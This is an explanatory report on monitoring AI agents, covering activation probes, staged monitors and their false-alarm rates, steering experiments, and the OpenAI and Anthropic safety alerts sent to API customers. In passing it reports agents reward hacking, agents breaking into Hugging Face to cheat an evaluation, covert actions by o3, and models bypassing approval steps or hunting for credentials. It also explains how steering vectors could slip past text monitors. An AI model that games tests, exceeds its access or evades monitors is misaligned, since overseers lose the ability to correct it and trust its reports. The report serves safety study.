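A monitor that catches 93% of attacks and flags 5.5% of harmless sessions sounds accurate enough to act on. Suppose, however, that a provider handles a million sessions and that 1,000 of them are malicious:

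| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 930 | 54,945 | 55,875 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 944,055 | 944,125 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged session in 60 is malicious. In general, if π is the share of sessions that are malicious, r the share of those that the monitor catches and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags, then

share of flags that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

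Half the flags in this example would be correct only if f fell from 5.5% to about 0.09% with no loss in r. The share of malicious sessions matters just as much. If a tenth of sessions were malicious, as might be true of accounts that a provider already suspects, 65% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

A probe's score reflects the mix of examples in its training data, which usually contains a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Nearly half of the conversations in Alfano and colleagues' training set contained something harmful. So although the score lies between 0 and 1, it is not the probability that a session is malicious.

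A provider that blocked every flagged session would block 59 harmless ones for each attack. A customer with no attackers among its staff would get only false alarms. If the payroll company ran 400 agent sessions a day, about 22 would set off the monitor, and its engineers would soon learn to ignore it.

### Adding a second check

Providers deal with this by using the probe only to choose which traffic to check more closely. In the example above, suppose that a text monitor checks the 55,875 flagged sessions, confirms 95% of the malicious ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 884 correct flags and 549 false ones. Checking only this 5.6% of the traffic would cost about $11,200 instead of $200,000, plus $185 for the probe, provided that the flagged sessions are no longer than average. The 70 attacks that the probe missed never reach the text monitor, which is a reason to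 set the probe's threshold low.

Cunningham and colleagues built two versions of such a system for Anthropic. In the first, a small language model read every exchange and sent about 10% of them to a model that used three times as much compute. If the larger model uses c compute per exchange, the system averages c/3 + 0.1c, or about 0.43c, with 77% of that going to the small model. In the second version, a linear probe replaced the small model and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute, so the average falls to about 0.055c. Cunningham and colleagues report this as an eightfold reduction, which comes almost entirely from no longer running a language model on every exchange. The reduction was about fortyfold compared with an earlier design in which one classifier read everything.

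When the second stage of this system examines an exchange, the probe's opinion still counts:

z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier)

The probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, even though the two text classifiers took more compute. The probe alone was nearly as good as the small classifier at catching attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

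Anthropic tested the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which recorded what the system would have blocked. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of those the probe passed on. Some of those may have been real attempts at misuse, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%. The version with a small language model in place of the probe had refused fewer requests, 0.036%.

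People paid to attack the system spent about 1,700 hours on it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The paper ranks this as its most robust system, but that ranking depends on very few weaknesses. The earlier two-stage system had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate 198,000 attempts would be expected to find between one and two. The evidence that the new system costs less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure.

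Kramár and colleagues' system uses a language model as a second check only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. It accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and treats those that score above the upper one as attacks. A combination of their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though again the uncertainties overlap. This design saves money on obvious attacks as well as on obviously harmless prompts, but unlike Anthropic's system, it can treat a prompt as an attack based on the probe's score alone.

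OpenAI uses even more stages to monitor its own internal use of models. The stages after the probes are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

### Long agent sessions

An agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, most of them harmless even if the session as a whole is harmful. A monitor that only flags the session is little help in deciding which command to stop, so Alfano and colleagues designed their probe to locate the harmful part.

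The researchers had a language model divide about 52,000 training conversations into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and label more than a million of them as harmful or harmless. Their probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 weights. It keeps a running summary of the conversation in 128 numbers and updates it at every token, so each score reflects earlier messages as well as the current one. The researchers compared the probe with text monitors, including Kimi K3, on 6,282 other conversations. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate set.

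| | Probe | Kimi K3 as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught, stricter threshold | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, stricter threshold | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, but the probe also flagged more harmless passages at that setting. For whole sessions, the two monitors were almost equally good at the looser threshold, and the probe was clearly better at the stricter one. If 1,000 in a million sessions were harmful, the probe at its stricter threshold would correctly flag about 800 of them and falsely flag about 9,800 harmless ones. Roughly one flag in 13 would be correct, but the probe would miss about 140 more harmful sessions than at the looser threshold.

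The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because the test labels came from the same elaborate process as its million training labels. The probe had therefore learned to imitate the standard the researchers judged it by, whereas Kimi K3 had a written policy and one attempt per passage. All three text monitors did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates on a public set of isolated requests about cyberattacks, a format that the probe's training had not emphasised.

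One test session resembles something that could happen at the payroll company. A user asked an agent to destroy a billing system's records, describing this as a routine step in closing an account, and the agent prepared to do it. The probe flagged the request, then the agent's reasoning and command. Kimi K3 read the same passages and flagged neither. The session was synthetic, and the researchers picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

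For someone who wants to stop a command, timing matters as much as accuracy. Of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, the probe's first flag came before the first harmful passage in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795, and the probe never flagged the other 168. So in about two thirds of the sessions, the first flag came by the end of the first harmful passage. A passage may contain both the agent's reasoning and the command it leads to, so a flag during the passage can still come in time to stop the command, but the labels are too coarse to show how often it does.

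The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions by real users, some of them a million tokens long. This is the best result for a business with ordinary traffic, and far below the probe's false-alarm rate on the test set, whose harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. A company like the payroll firm, with 400 sessions a day, would get about two false alarms a day. The three text monitors each flagged at most 0.09% of the sessions, though they evaluated each session as a whole, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

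### Catching an agent that cheats

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, notes that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's systems both focus on misuse. The Reflection AI probe does too. All three are meant to catch users who want something harmful, whereas the payroll company mostly wants to know whether its agent is misbehaving toward a user who wants something reasonable.

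The closest published work is on reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts.

Goodfire found its signal by an even simpler method than fitting a probe. The researchers wrote simple code examples with and without cheating, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

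v = mean(h | cheating) − mean(h | no cheating)

The result is a direction in activation space. To find out what it represented, the researchers looked for internet texts that produced the strongest activations along it. One was about computer makers who tune their machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in its images to cheat. Neither text resembles the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents cheating in a fairly general sense. It is weaker evidence for the word "know" in the title, since a model could represent the idea of cheating just because the task evokes it.

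Goodfire trained probes to detect this signal and reports that they caught cases that a language model reading the chain of thought had missed. Such a check could help when models tamper with their own transcripts, as some tried to do in a July 2026 incident that Goodfire recalls. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. To show that probes are better than chain-of-thought monitors, though, one would also need to count the cases that the monitors caught and the probes missed, at the same rate of false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes, which suggests that each method would catch some cases the other missed, and that using both would work better than using either alone.

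*Rogue AI Agents* raises the related doubt that a probe may partly pick up evidence already in the text. If an agent has just written that it will look for the answer key, its activations will reflect those words, and a text monitor could also have caught the plan. The paper concludes that signals of risk are detectable inside an agent before it acts, but leaves open whether monitoring them catches failures that existing monitors miss.

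### When the figures stop applying

Each figure so far describes one probe on one dataset, and live traffic may differ from that data. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on both synthetic data and data from actual deployments. At the looser threshold, it caught 97.8% of harmful sessions and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones in the synthetic data, compared with 92.5% and 6.9% in the deployment data. The gap in harmful sessions caught was much wider at the stricter threshold, with 92.1% in the synthetic data and 72.7% in deployment. A provider that tested a monitor only on examples it had generated itself would overestimate how well the monitor works in deployment.

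The choice of probe input may help with this. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a detector of personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features generalized from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. They performed about as well as a language model on the same task and cost far less.

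Labels can also cover the wrong behaviour. Goodfire's rate of 50% to 96% covers models that recognise they are in an evaluation, reason about hidden tests or copy a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem themselves. A company might care about an agent that tampers with its tests but not about one that remembers a standard solution. A probe trained on the broad definition would flag both, and its score would not show which had occurred.

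A language model produced the labels for the Reflection AI probe, and some were probably wrong. In sessions that contained something harmful, the probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. When the researchers read the flagged passages, many seemed harmful. The researchers also excluded passages that the labelling model could not decide on from both training and testing. These are likely to be the hardest cases, so accuracy on real traffic may be lower than the published figures.

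A probe's performance depends on whether its training labels apply to individual passages or whole sessions. The researchers trained matching probes on each kind of label and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For finding harmful requests, passage labels gave about 0.90 and session labels about 0.64. For deciding whether a session contained any harm, session labels were slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95. Passage labels would therefore better suit a customer who wants an agent stopped at the right command, while session labels would suit one who wants a weekly list of suspicious sessions.

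Some users will also find ways around any probe, as they do with text monitors.

Finally, a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. The weights w depend on how that model arranges its activations, and further training can change the arrangement. When a provider releases a new version, it has to test the old probe again and will often have to record new activations, train a new probe and choose a new threshold. Retraining the Reflection AI probe would mean running more than 2 billion tokens of training conversations through the new model. A score of 0.8 from one version may also not mean the same as 0.8 from the next, so a company that had built its own rules around such scores would have to check those rules after every update. The Reflection AI probe also has one definition of cyber misuse built into it, so a customer with a different policy would need a different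 probe. Alfano and colleagues hope to develop probes that accept a written description of what to detect, as text monitors already do.

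## What can steering do that prompting cannot?

A direction that helps a monitor detect a trait can also be used to change the model's behaviour. Goodfire obtained its direction for cheating by subtracting one average activation from another, and much steering starts with the same subtraction. A monitor measures how far each activation points along the direction, while a steering tool pushes the activation along it or away from it.

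### Adding a direction or removing it

Suppose a researcher wants to find out how a model represents being tested. The researcher writes two sets of prompts that match except that one set describes a test, runs both through the model and records the activations at one layer. Subtracting the average activation for the ordinary prompts from the average for the test prompts gives the direction v.

In a model with three-number activations, two test prompts might give (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average (3, 2, 2). Two ordinary prompts might give (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, −1), which average (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction v = (2, 1, 2). Averaging over many prompts cancels most of what is unrelated to tests, as long as the two sets don't also differ in some other way.

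While the model runs, the simplest use of v is to add a multiple of it to the activation at each token:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Another method removes whatever amount of v the activation contains:

h′ = h − ((h·v)/(v·v)) v

The fraction gives the number of copies of v in h, and the formula subtracts exactly that many.

| Token | h | Copies of v in h | Result of adding v with α = −1 | Result of removing v |
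|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 1.5) | 1 | (1, −1, −0.5) | (1, −1, −0.5) |
| 2 | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | (−1, −1, −3) | (1, 0, −1) |

Both methods change the first token in the same way. The second token contained no v, so removal doesn't change it, while the fixed push leaves it with −1 copies of v. The two ordinary prompts each contained a third of a copy, so −1 is well outside the range that the researcher observed. Removal avoids pushing tokens outside that range and needs no α, but it can't strengthen a trait.

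Too large an α damages the output because v then outweighs everything else in the vector. With α = 10, the first token's vector becomes (23, 10, 21.5), which is about ten times as long as before and points almost exactly along v. The part of h unrelated to v falls from 45% of the vector's length to less than 5%. Most current language models rescale these vectors to a standard size before each layer uses them, so that part, which may hold the topic, the grammar and the file the agent is editing, shrinks almost to nothing. The later layers also receive vectors unlike any that occurred in training.

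### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic showed that boosting a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) then examined whether the same method could reduce social bias. The researchers picked 29 sparse autoencoder features related to bias and politics, added each one at strengths from −20 to 20, and tested the model for bias and general knowledge. Between −5 and 5, steering did little harm to the model's knowledge scores for any of the 29 features. Outside that range, the scores fell sharply.

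Boosting a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" cut the model's age bias by 17% and its overall bias by about 3%. But a feature for awareness of gender bias raised gender bias by 10% between the two ends of the safe range, and age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed them by only 3.9%.

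A feature gets its name only from the texts that activate it, so boosting it may not produce matching behaviour. In a small comparison on the political questions, Anthropic also found that prompting was about as effective as steering and had similar side effects.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger comparison, had small open models answer ordinary instructions while bringing in one of 500 concepts. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning, and most steering methods scored far lower. For every steering method, stronger steering made answers less relevant to the instruction.

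A direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for steering a model toward it. In tests by Wu and colleagues, linear probes averaged 0.94 at detecting concepts, where 0.5 is chance. Steering with the same probes' directions averaged 0.098 out of 2, compared with 0.894 for prompting.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason by measuring what a prompt does to activations. They ran the same reply through a model with and without an instruction in front of it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They therefore let a small probe set the strength at each token:

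h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations match those a successful prompt produces. The table compares scores on the concept test for two versions of Google's Gemma 2.

| Method | 2 billion weights | 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | Not tested |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
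| Difference of averages, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, one layer | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, same push at every token, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, push varies by token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The new method beat prompting on both models, although its answers on the smaller one were noticeably less relevant to the question. Even the fixed push beat prompting or nearly matched it, so the earlier poor scores came largely from how researchers found the vectors and where they applied them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) makes a similar case for sparse autoencoders, which came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark with a better way of choosing and labelling features.

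Results were mixed for instructions about format, such as writing in a given number of sections. The best steering method beat prompting on two of four models, but the largest model followed 71.9% of instructions with steering and 85.7% with prompting. One difficulty is that a single vector for "divide the answer into sections" can't specify how many sections to write. Combining steering with prompting worked better than prompting alone. With one combination, the largest model followed 93.1% of instructions with almost no loss of coherence, though on another model it made the text clearly less coherent.

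*From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that comparisons with fine-tuning are rarer. It argues that steering has the advantage of being local and reversible, because it leaves the weights unchanged. A provider could in principle steer one customer's requests without affecting another's.

None of the models in these comparisons had more than 9 billion parameters, and prompting worked much better on the larger Gemma model than on the smaller one. A company that wants a certain tone or format from a leading closed model therefore probably loses little by having only prompts.

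### Testing a model that suspects a test

Prompts work much less well for finding out how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test. A tester could add a sentence saying that the situation is real, but real users seldom write that, and the sentence brings up the possibility of a test. Steering can weaken the model's representation of being tested without changing the prompt.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Opus 4.6, using four directions built from contrasting prompts. One direction came from a single pair of sentences. The first described the assistant as being tested through a simulated conversation, and the second described it as having a conversation with a user. Another direction came from contrasting fictional scenarios with real ones. The researchers scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 matched the average length of an activation in the middle of the model, then subtracted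 them at every layer with a strength of 0.1. Much stronger steering produced odd output. As a control, they steered with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Only the direction for testing versus conversation had a sizeable effect. When steered with it, Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often in automated audits and misbehaved more, mainly by cooperating with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying it. Its misbehaviour rate rose above that of unsteered Opus 4.5 but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero under every kind of steering. Steering also did not improve the model's scores on two sets of biology questions, so the researchers found no sign that it had been hiding knowledge there.

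The blackmail result is less reassuring than it looks, because steering removed most of the model's talk about being tested but only some of its apparent awareness. When the researchers read the steered model's activations with an activation oracle, they found signs of suspicion less often than before, but still fairly often.

The rise in cooperation with misuse has at least three possible explanations. First, Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests indicate. Second, the model may recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, in which case steering disabled a defence that would also work with real users. Third, according to Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, subtracting the direction for testing versus conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational.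 A friendlier model might go along with more requests whether or not it believes it is being tested, and the sentences about trains do not control for that.

Anthropic used different steering directions for the early version of Mythos Preview, including one that contrasted an agent that behaves differently when watched with one that does not. Steering modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse, but the model still misbehaved less often than the unsteered Opus 4.6. Anthropic graded deception from 0 to 10, and no transcript scored above 4 even with steering.

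For Mythos 5, the researchers cut the steering strength to 0.01 and used 200 scenarios in which the model tended to mention being tested. The direction for behaving differently when watched had the clearest effect. The types of misbehaviour that increased most were accepting claims of authorisation that the model could not verify and bypassing approval steps, both of which would matter to the payroll company. In the most affected transcripts, the model often noted a concern in its reasoning but went ahead. Some of the irrelevant control directions raised misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from reduced awareness of being tested.

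### Editing the reasoning instead

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often o3 takes covert actions, in which a model secretly withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Removing written reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%, Apollo Research reports.

The starting rates differ, presumably because the first set of samples already contained thoughts about tests and the second did not. The rate without such thoughts was about 24% in both cases, which fits this explanation. Inserting the thoughts had only about half the effect of removing them, perhaps because a sentence written by someone else fits less naturally with the rest of the reasoning.

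Editing the text is better evidence than the steering experiments that awareness affects behaviour, because the researchers intervened in both directions and could read exactly what they changed. A steering vector labelled "testing" may carry friendliness or anything else that differed between the two sets of prompts used to make it. However, editing text can only remove suspicions that the model has written down, so it would miss most of the awareness that Anthropic detected in Mythos Preview.

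A customer can't run either experiment through an ordinary API, but it can make its tests more realistic. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed the least awareness of being tested in audits based on real coding sessions. Probes barely distinguished these audits from actual use, though natural language autoencoders and follow-up questions to the model still revealed more suspicion in the audits than in real sessions. The payroll company could build tests from its own past sessions without access to activations.

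### Making an agent more careful

Steering can also change a model's behavior partway through a real task. The probe results for Mythos Preview had shown only a correlation between calm emotions and destructive actions, so Anthropic tested for a causal link by steering an earlier version of the model. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before the agent did something destructive and had the model continue from there. Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and do more damage, while steering toward frustration or paranoia, or toward traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious", had the opposite effect.

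A payroll company might want its agent to be more cautious. It can ask for caution in the prompt, but Heyman and Vandeputte note that malicious instructions in a file can override a prompt. A steering vector is not text, so those instructions cannot contradict it in the same way. It is not yet known whether steering would resist such an attack better than prompting does on a leading model.

Customers would also need to test the steering strength carefully, because a moderate boost to a feature could have the opposite effect of a strong one. In one session, Mythos Preview had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it was not supposed to have. Weakening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search, because the model no longer considered it and worked on the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the same feature also stopped the search, because the model flagged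 the task as unsafe and refused. In other sessions, a moderate boost made bad behaviour more common and a stronger one made it less common. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and the idea that it is wrong.

### Why writing is more sensitive than reading

In 2024, Anthropic invited outside developers to apply for a Beta Steering API, which let selected developers adjust a subset of Claude's internal features and came with documentation and example code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported that the company wanted testers to share their projects in return. Anthropic's terms allowed developers to use the API only for experiments, not in production or in apps for customers. Developers also had to agree not to use steering to bypass Claude's ethical training, and Anthropic could monitor their use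 and withdraw access at any time.

It is unclear what happened to the API. By May 2026, Apollo Research was asking companies to give external evaluators steerable versions of their models, which suggests that steering had not become a standard offering, even for evaluators.

The terms reflect a real difference between reading activations and changing them. Someone who can only read a closed model's activations could calculate the direction that separates requests it refuses from requests it accepts, but could not apply it. With write access, they could subtract that direction from every activation to try to get answers the model was safety-trained to withhold. Anthropic already uses such refusal directions in its own tests, including the biology tests of Opus 4.6. Heyman and Vandeputte steered small open models toward being "evil", sycophantic and prone to invent facts, using only 20 training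 questions and a handful of instructions for each trait. They were comparing methods, but someone with worse aims could use the same procedure.

Steering can also get around checks on a customer's prompts. A text monitor can read an instruction to ignore safety rules, but it can't read a steering vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers, and the prompt that accompanies the vector may be harmless. The provider could still check the replies. It could also restrict customers to approved directions, but it would have to test what each one does at each strength, because the label may mislead. For example, steering toward "relaxed" led to more destructive actions in Mythos Preview's coding sessions, although the label sounds like a safe choice for a friendlier assistant.

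Providers can misuse write access as well. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a hidden safeguard against requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), that it would limit the model's effectiveness through methods like altered prompts, steering vectors or light fine-tuning, without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After criticism, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and two days after the release it revised the card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead. Under the original design, customers who triggered the safeguard would have received worse answers and could not have told from the text that Anthropic was the cause.

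## What safety signals do providers and hosts pass to customers today?

An API can reveal interventions like the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 by returning information such as an error code or a category of concern alongside the text. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for some of their safety systems, but their customers learn much less than the companies' own staff.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

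OpenAI rebuilt its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Until then, its monitoring had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or internal task in which a model used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it samples and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute at each stage. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any reasoning available to them and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

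OpenAI numbers the automated stages from Layer 0, the probes, to Layer 3, after which people take over.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If an agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

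OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers, though this varies widely between tasks. Probes need very little compute, so most of the 20% probably goes to the later stages of monitoring.

OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools. In August, it extended the requirement to every internal use of GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, that involves tools.

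### Which customer requests OpenAI monitors

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, with a monitoring system for customers' agents as well. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the system covers all use of tools in Astra's external deployment and "parallels our internal setup". The company's developer guide is more specific. Coverage depends on which of two APIs a customer uses, the Responses API or Chat Completions, and on how the customer's software continues a conversation:

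| Type of request | Does OpenAI monitor it? | Can the customer receive alerts? | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API with none of these | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | Not with this system | No | No |

The three mechanisms in the first row help OpenAI recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation. Persisted reasoning carries the model's earlier reasoning into the next request, a WebSocket is a connection that stays open between requests, and compaction shortens a long conversation so that it can continue. If the payroll company's agent used none of them, it might resend its whole history with each request, and OpenAI would have no reliable way to connect the new request to the one it had flagged.

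OpenAI's documents are not quite consistent about which requests OpenAI monitors. The help article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* lists only the requests in the first row as monitored. The safety overview's phrase "all tool-using inference" is consistent with the developer guide only if no customer uses Astra with tools through Chat Completions, or if the phrase is loose. The safest choice for the payroll company is to use one of the three mechanisms because, according to both the guide and the help article, OpenAI monitors those requests and can stop them.

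### What happens when OpenAI stops an agent

Suppose the payroll company's agent decides that some clients' records are wrong and writes a command to change 40 of them. The company's software receives the command, runs it immediately, and sends the result back to OpenAI so the model can continue.

OpenAI's monitor works asynchronously, which means it doesn't hold back the reply while checking it. By the time it flags the command, the 40 records may already have changed. It can still block the next request, in which case the company's software receives an HTTP 403 error (a refused request) with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The error can arrive partway through the model's next reply if streaming has already begun, so the software has to check for it even after receiving some text.

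OpenAI tells developers not to retry automatically, but to stop carrying out the agent's actions, keep the relevant records and have a person compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. Stopping the conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and an API customer generally can't resume it. If the agent has changed 20 of 40 records when the error arrives, the company has to work out from its own logs which ones to restore.

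The monitor can also stop legitimate work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that this may happen to long-running agents and to tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A payroll company would therefore want its agent to work in steps that the company can undo or restart, whether or not it trusts the monitor.

### What an alert contains

The error reaches only the software that made the blocked request. A customer that wants a central record can also set up a webhook, an address on its own server where OpenAI sends notices. Each notice is an event called `safety.alert.created`, which contains an alert's ID but no details. The server then uses the ID to request the alert, which requires an API key with permission to read safety alerts.

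OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists nine fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `id` | The alert's ID |
| `object` | The type of record, always "safety.alert" |
| `created_at` | When OpenAI created the alert |
| `model` | The model, such as "gpt-6-astra" |
| `request_id` | The request that set off the alert |
| `response_id` | The model's response to it |
| `error_type` | One of four categories |
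| `reason` | A short description of the category, or nothing |
| `request_paused` | Whether OpenAI managed to register a block |

The four categories are potentially unintended data transfer, data access and destructive activity, plus "other". The payroll company would probably get a data transfer alert if its agent sent salary records to an outside address, and a destructive activity alert if the agent deleted them. No category specifically covers an agent that lies about having run its tests or invents a tax rule. These might fall under "other", but OpenAI describes the monitor as a check on consequential actions with data, so many such cases may never trigger an alert.

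The alert has no score, so the company can't tell a borderline case from a clear one or set its own threshold. It also doesn't include a transcript or identify the command that caused concern. The company has to use the response ID to find the response in its own logs, then work out which of the agent's actions looked wrong. This is possible only if the software saved the IDs.

The `reason` field adds almost nothing, because OpenAI derives it from the category. In OpenAI's example, the category is `potentially_unintended_data_access` and the reason is "Potentially unintended data access." The field is empty for customers with zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests. A company that handles salaries might well want zero data retention, and it would lose little from the alert because the category and both IDs are still there.

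A `request_paused` value of "true" means that OpenAI registered a block, but the agent may have continued for a while, and the block doesn't undo its earlier actions. OpenAI also cautions that the alerts are not a complete audit history. The payroll company could review every alert and calculate what share were justified, but it couldn't use the alerts to find out how many problems the monitor missed.

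### The same monitor in ChatGPT and Codex

People who use OpenAI's own products can do more about a flag than API customers can. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user can open "Review findings", read an explanation and compare it with what they asked for. In some cases they can then let the task continue. On mobile devices or under zero data retention, OpenAI can't give a detailed explanation and the chat can't resume. The help article tells API customers to look for an explanation in the error they receive, but they can never resume a stopped conversation.

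The review findings show that OpenAI can explain a flag in more detail than it does in its alerts. Alerts go to a company's central server, where the details might reach staff who shouldn't see them. But a customer that owns the data and the agent could reasonably want those details.

The way an engineer signs in also determines where alerts go. If the payroll company's engineers use Codex with an API key, their alerts go to the webhook for that API project. If they sign in through a ChatGPT workspace, the alerts arrive as a different event, `safety.org_alert.created`, and only a workspace owner can set up its webhook. A company that uses both sign-in methods needs the workspace webhook and a separate webhook for each API project it wants to track.

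### Do these alerts use activations?

In its published descriptions of the customer system, OpenAI doesn't specify whether the system uses activation classifiers. The strongest evidence that it does is indirect. OpenAI says the system parallels its internal setup, which starts with activation classifiers.

But when OpenAI describes the customer system, it mentions only text and actions. The developer guide says that the system "reviews model reasoning and actions asynchronously". OpenAI also describes classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions, and refers to "additional chain-of-thought monitoring". The same document mentions activation classifiers as a defence, introduced with GPT-5.6, against people who misuse the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI may have left these classifiers out of the customer system, or it may have described that system in less detail.

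It would make sense to use probes as a first stage for customers' traffic too, since they need less compute than the later stages. But this is a guess about how the systems are built, and customers can't check it because an alert doesn't show which stage triggered it.

The alerts can be useful even if no probe was involved. OpenAI's monitor has access to the model's reasoning, which API customers don't see in full, so an alert can be based on evidence that is missing from the payroll company's logs. But the company can't tell whether the monitor would detect a problem that appears only in the activations.

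### Anthropic's refusals

Anthropic's API uses classifiers to check Claude's replies as the model writes them, and ends a reply if they detect a possible violation of Anthropic's policies. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the customer then receives the text written so far, a stop reason of "refusal", and an object called `stop_details` with a category and an explanation. In Anthropic's example, the category is "cyber" and the explanation is that the request "could enable cyber harm".

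Like OpenAI's alerts, Anthropic's refusals don't include a score. The explanation again adds little to the category, at least in the example. Anthropic leaves the category empty when no named category fits the refusal, and the explanation empty when none is available for that category. The wording of the explanation may change, so developers shouldn't write software that depends on it.

A refusal is easy to overlook because it counts as a successful response, with the HTTP code 200. If the payroll company tracked only errors, it would miss these refusals. In a batch of requests processed together, a refused request also appears among the successes. The company also has to watch for two other kinds of refusal that have no such stop reason. Requests that fail an input check return an error, and when Claude itself declines, it says so in ordinary text.

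OpenAI tells customers to stop and investigate, because an agent may already have done something wrong. Anthropic instead suggests sending the refused request to another Claude model, and can do this automatically on its own servers for most models. The same model will usually refuse the request again, so a customer who wants to continue with it has to remove or rephrase the part of the conversation that caused the refusal, or start over.

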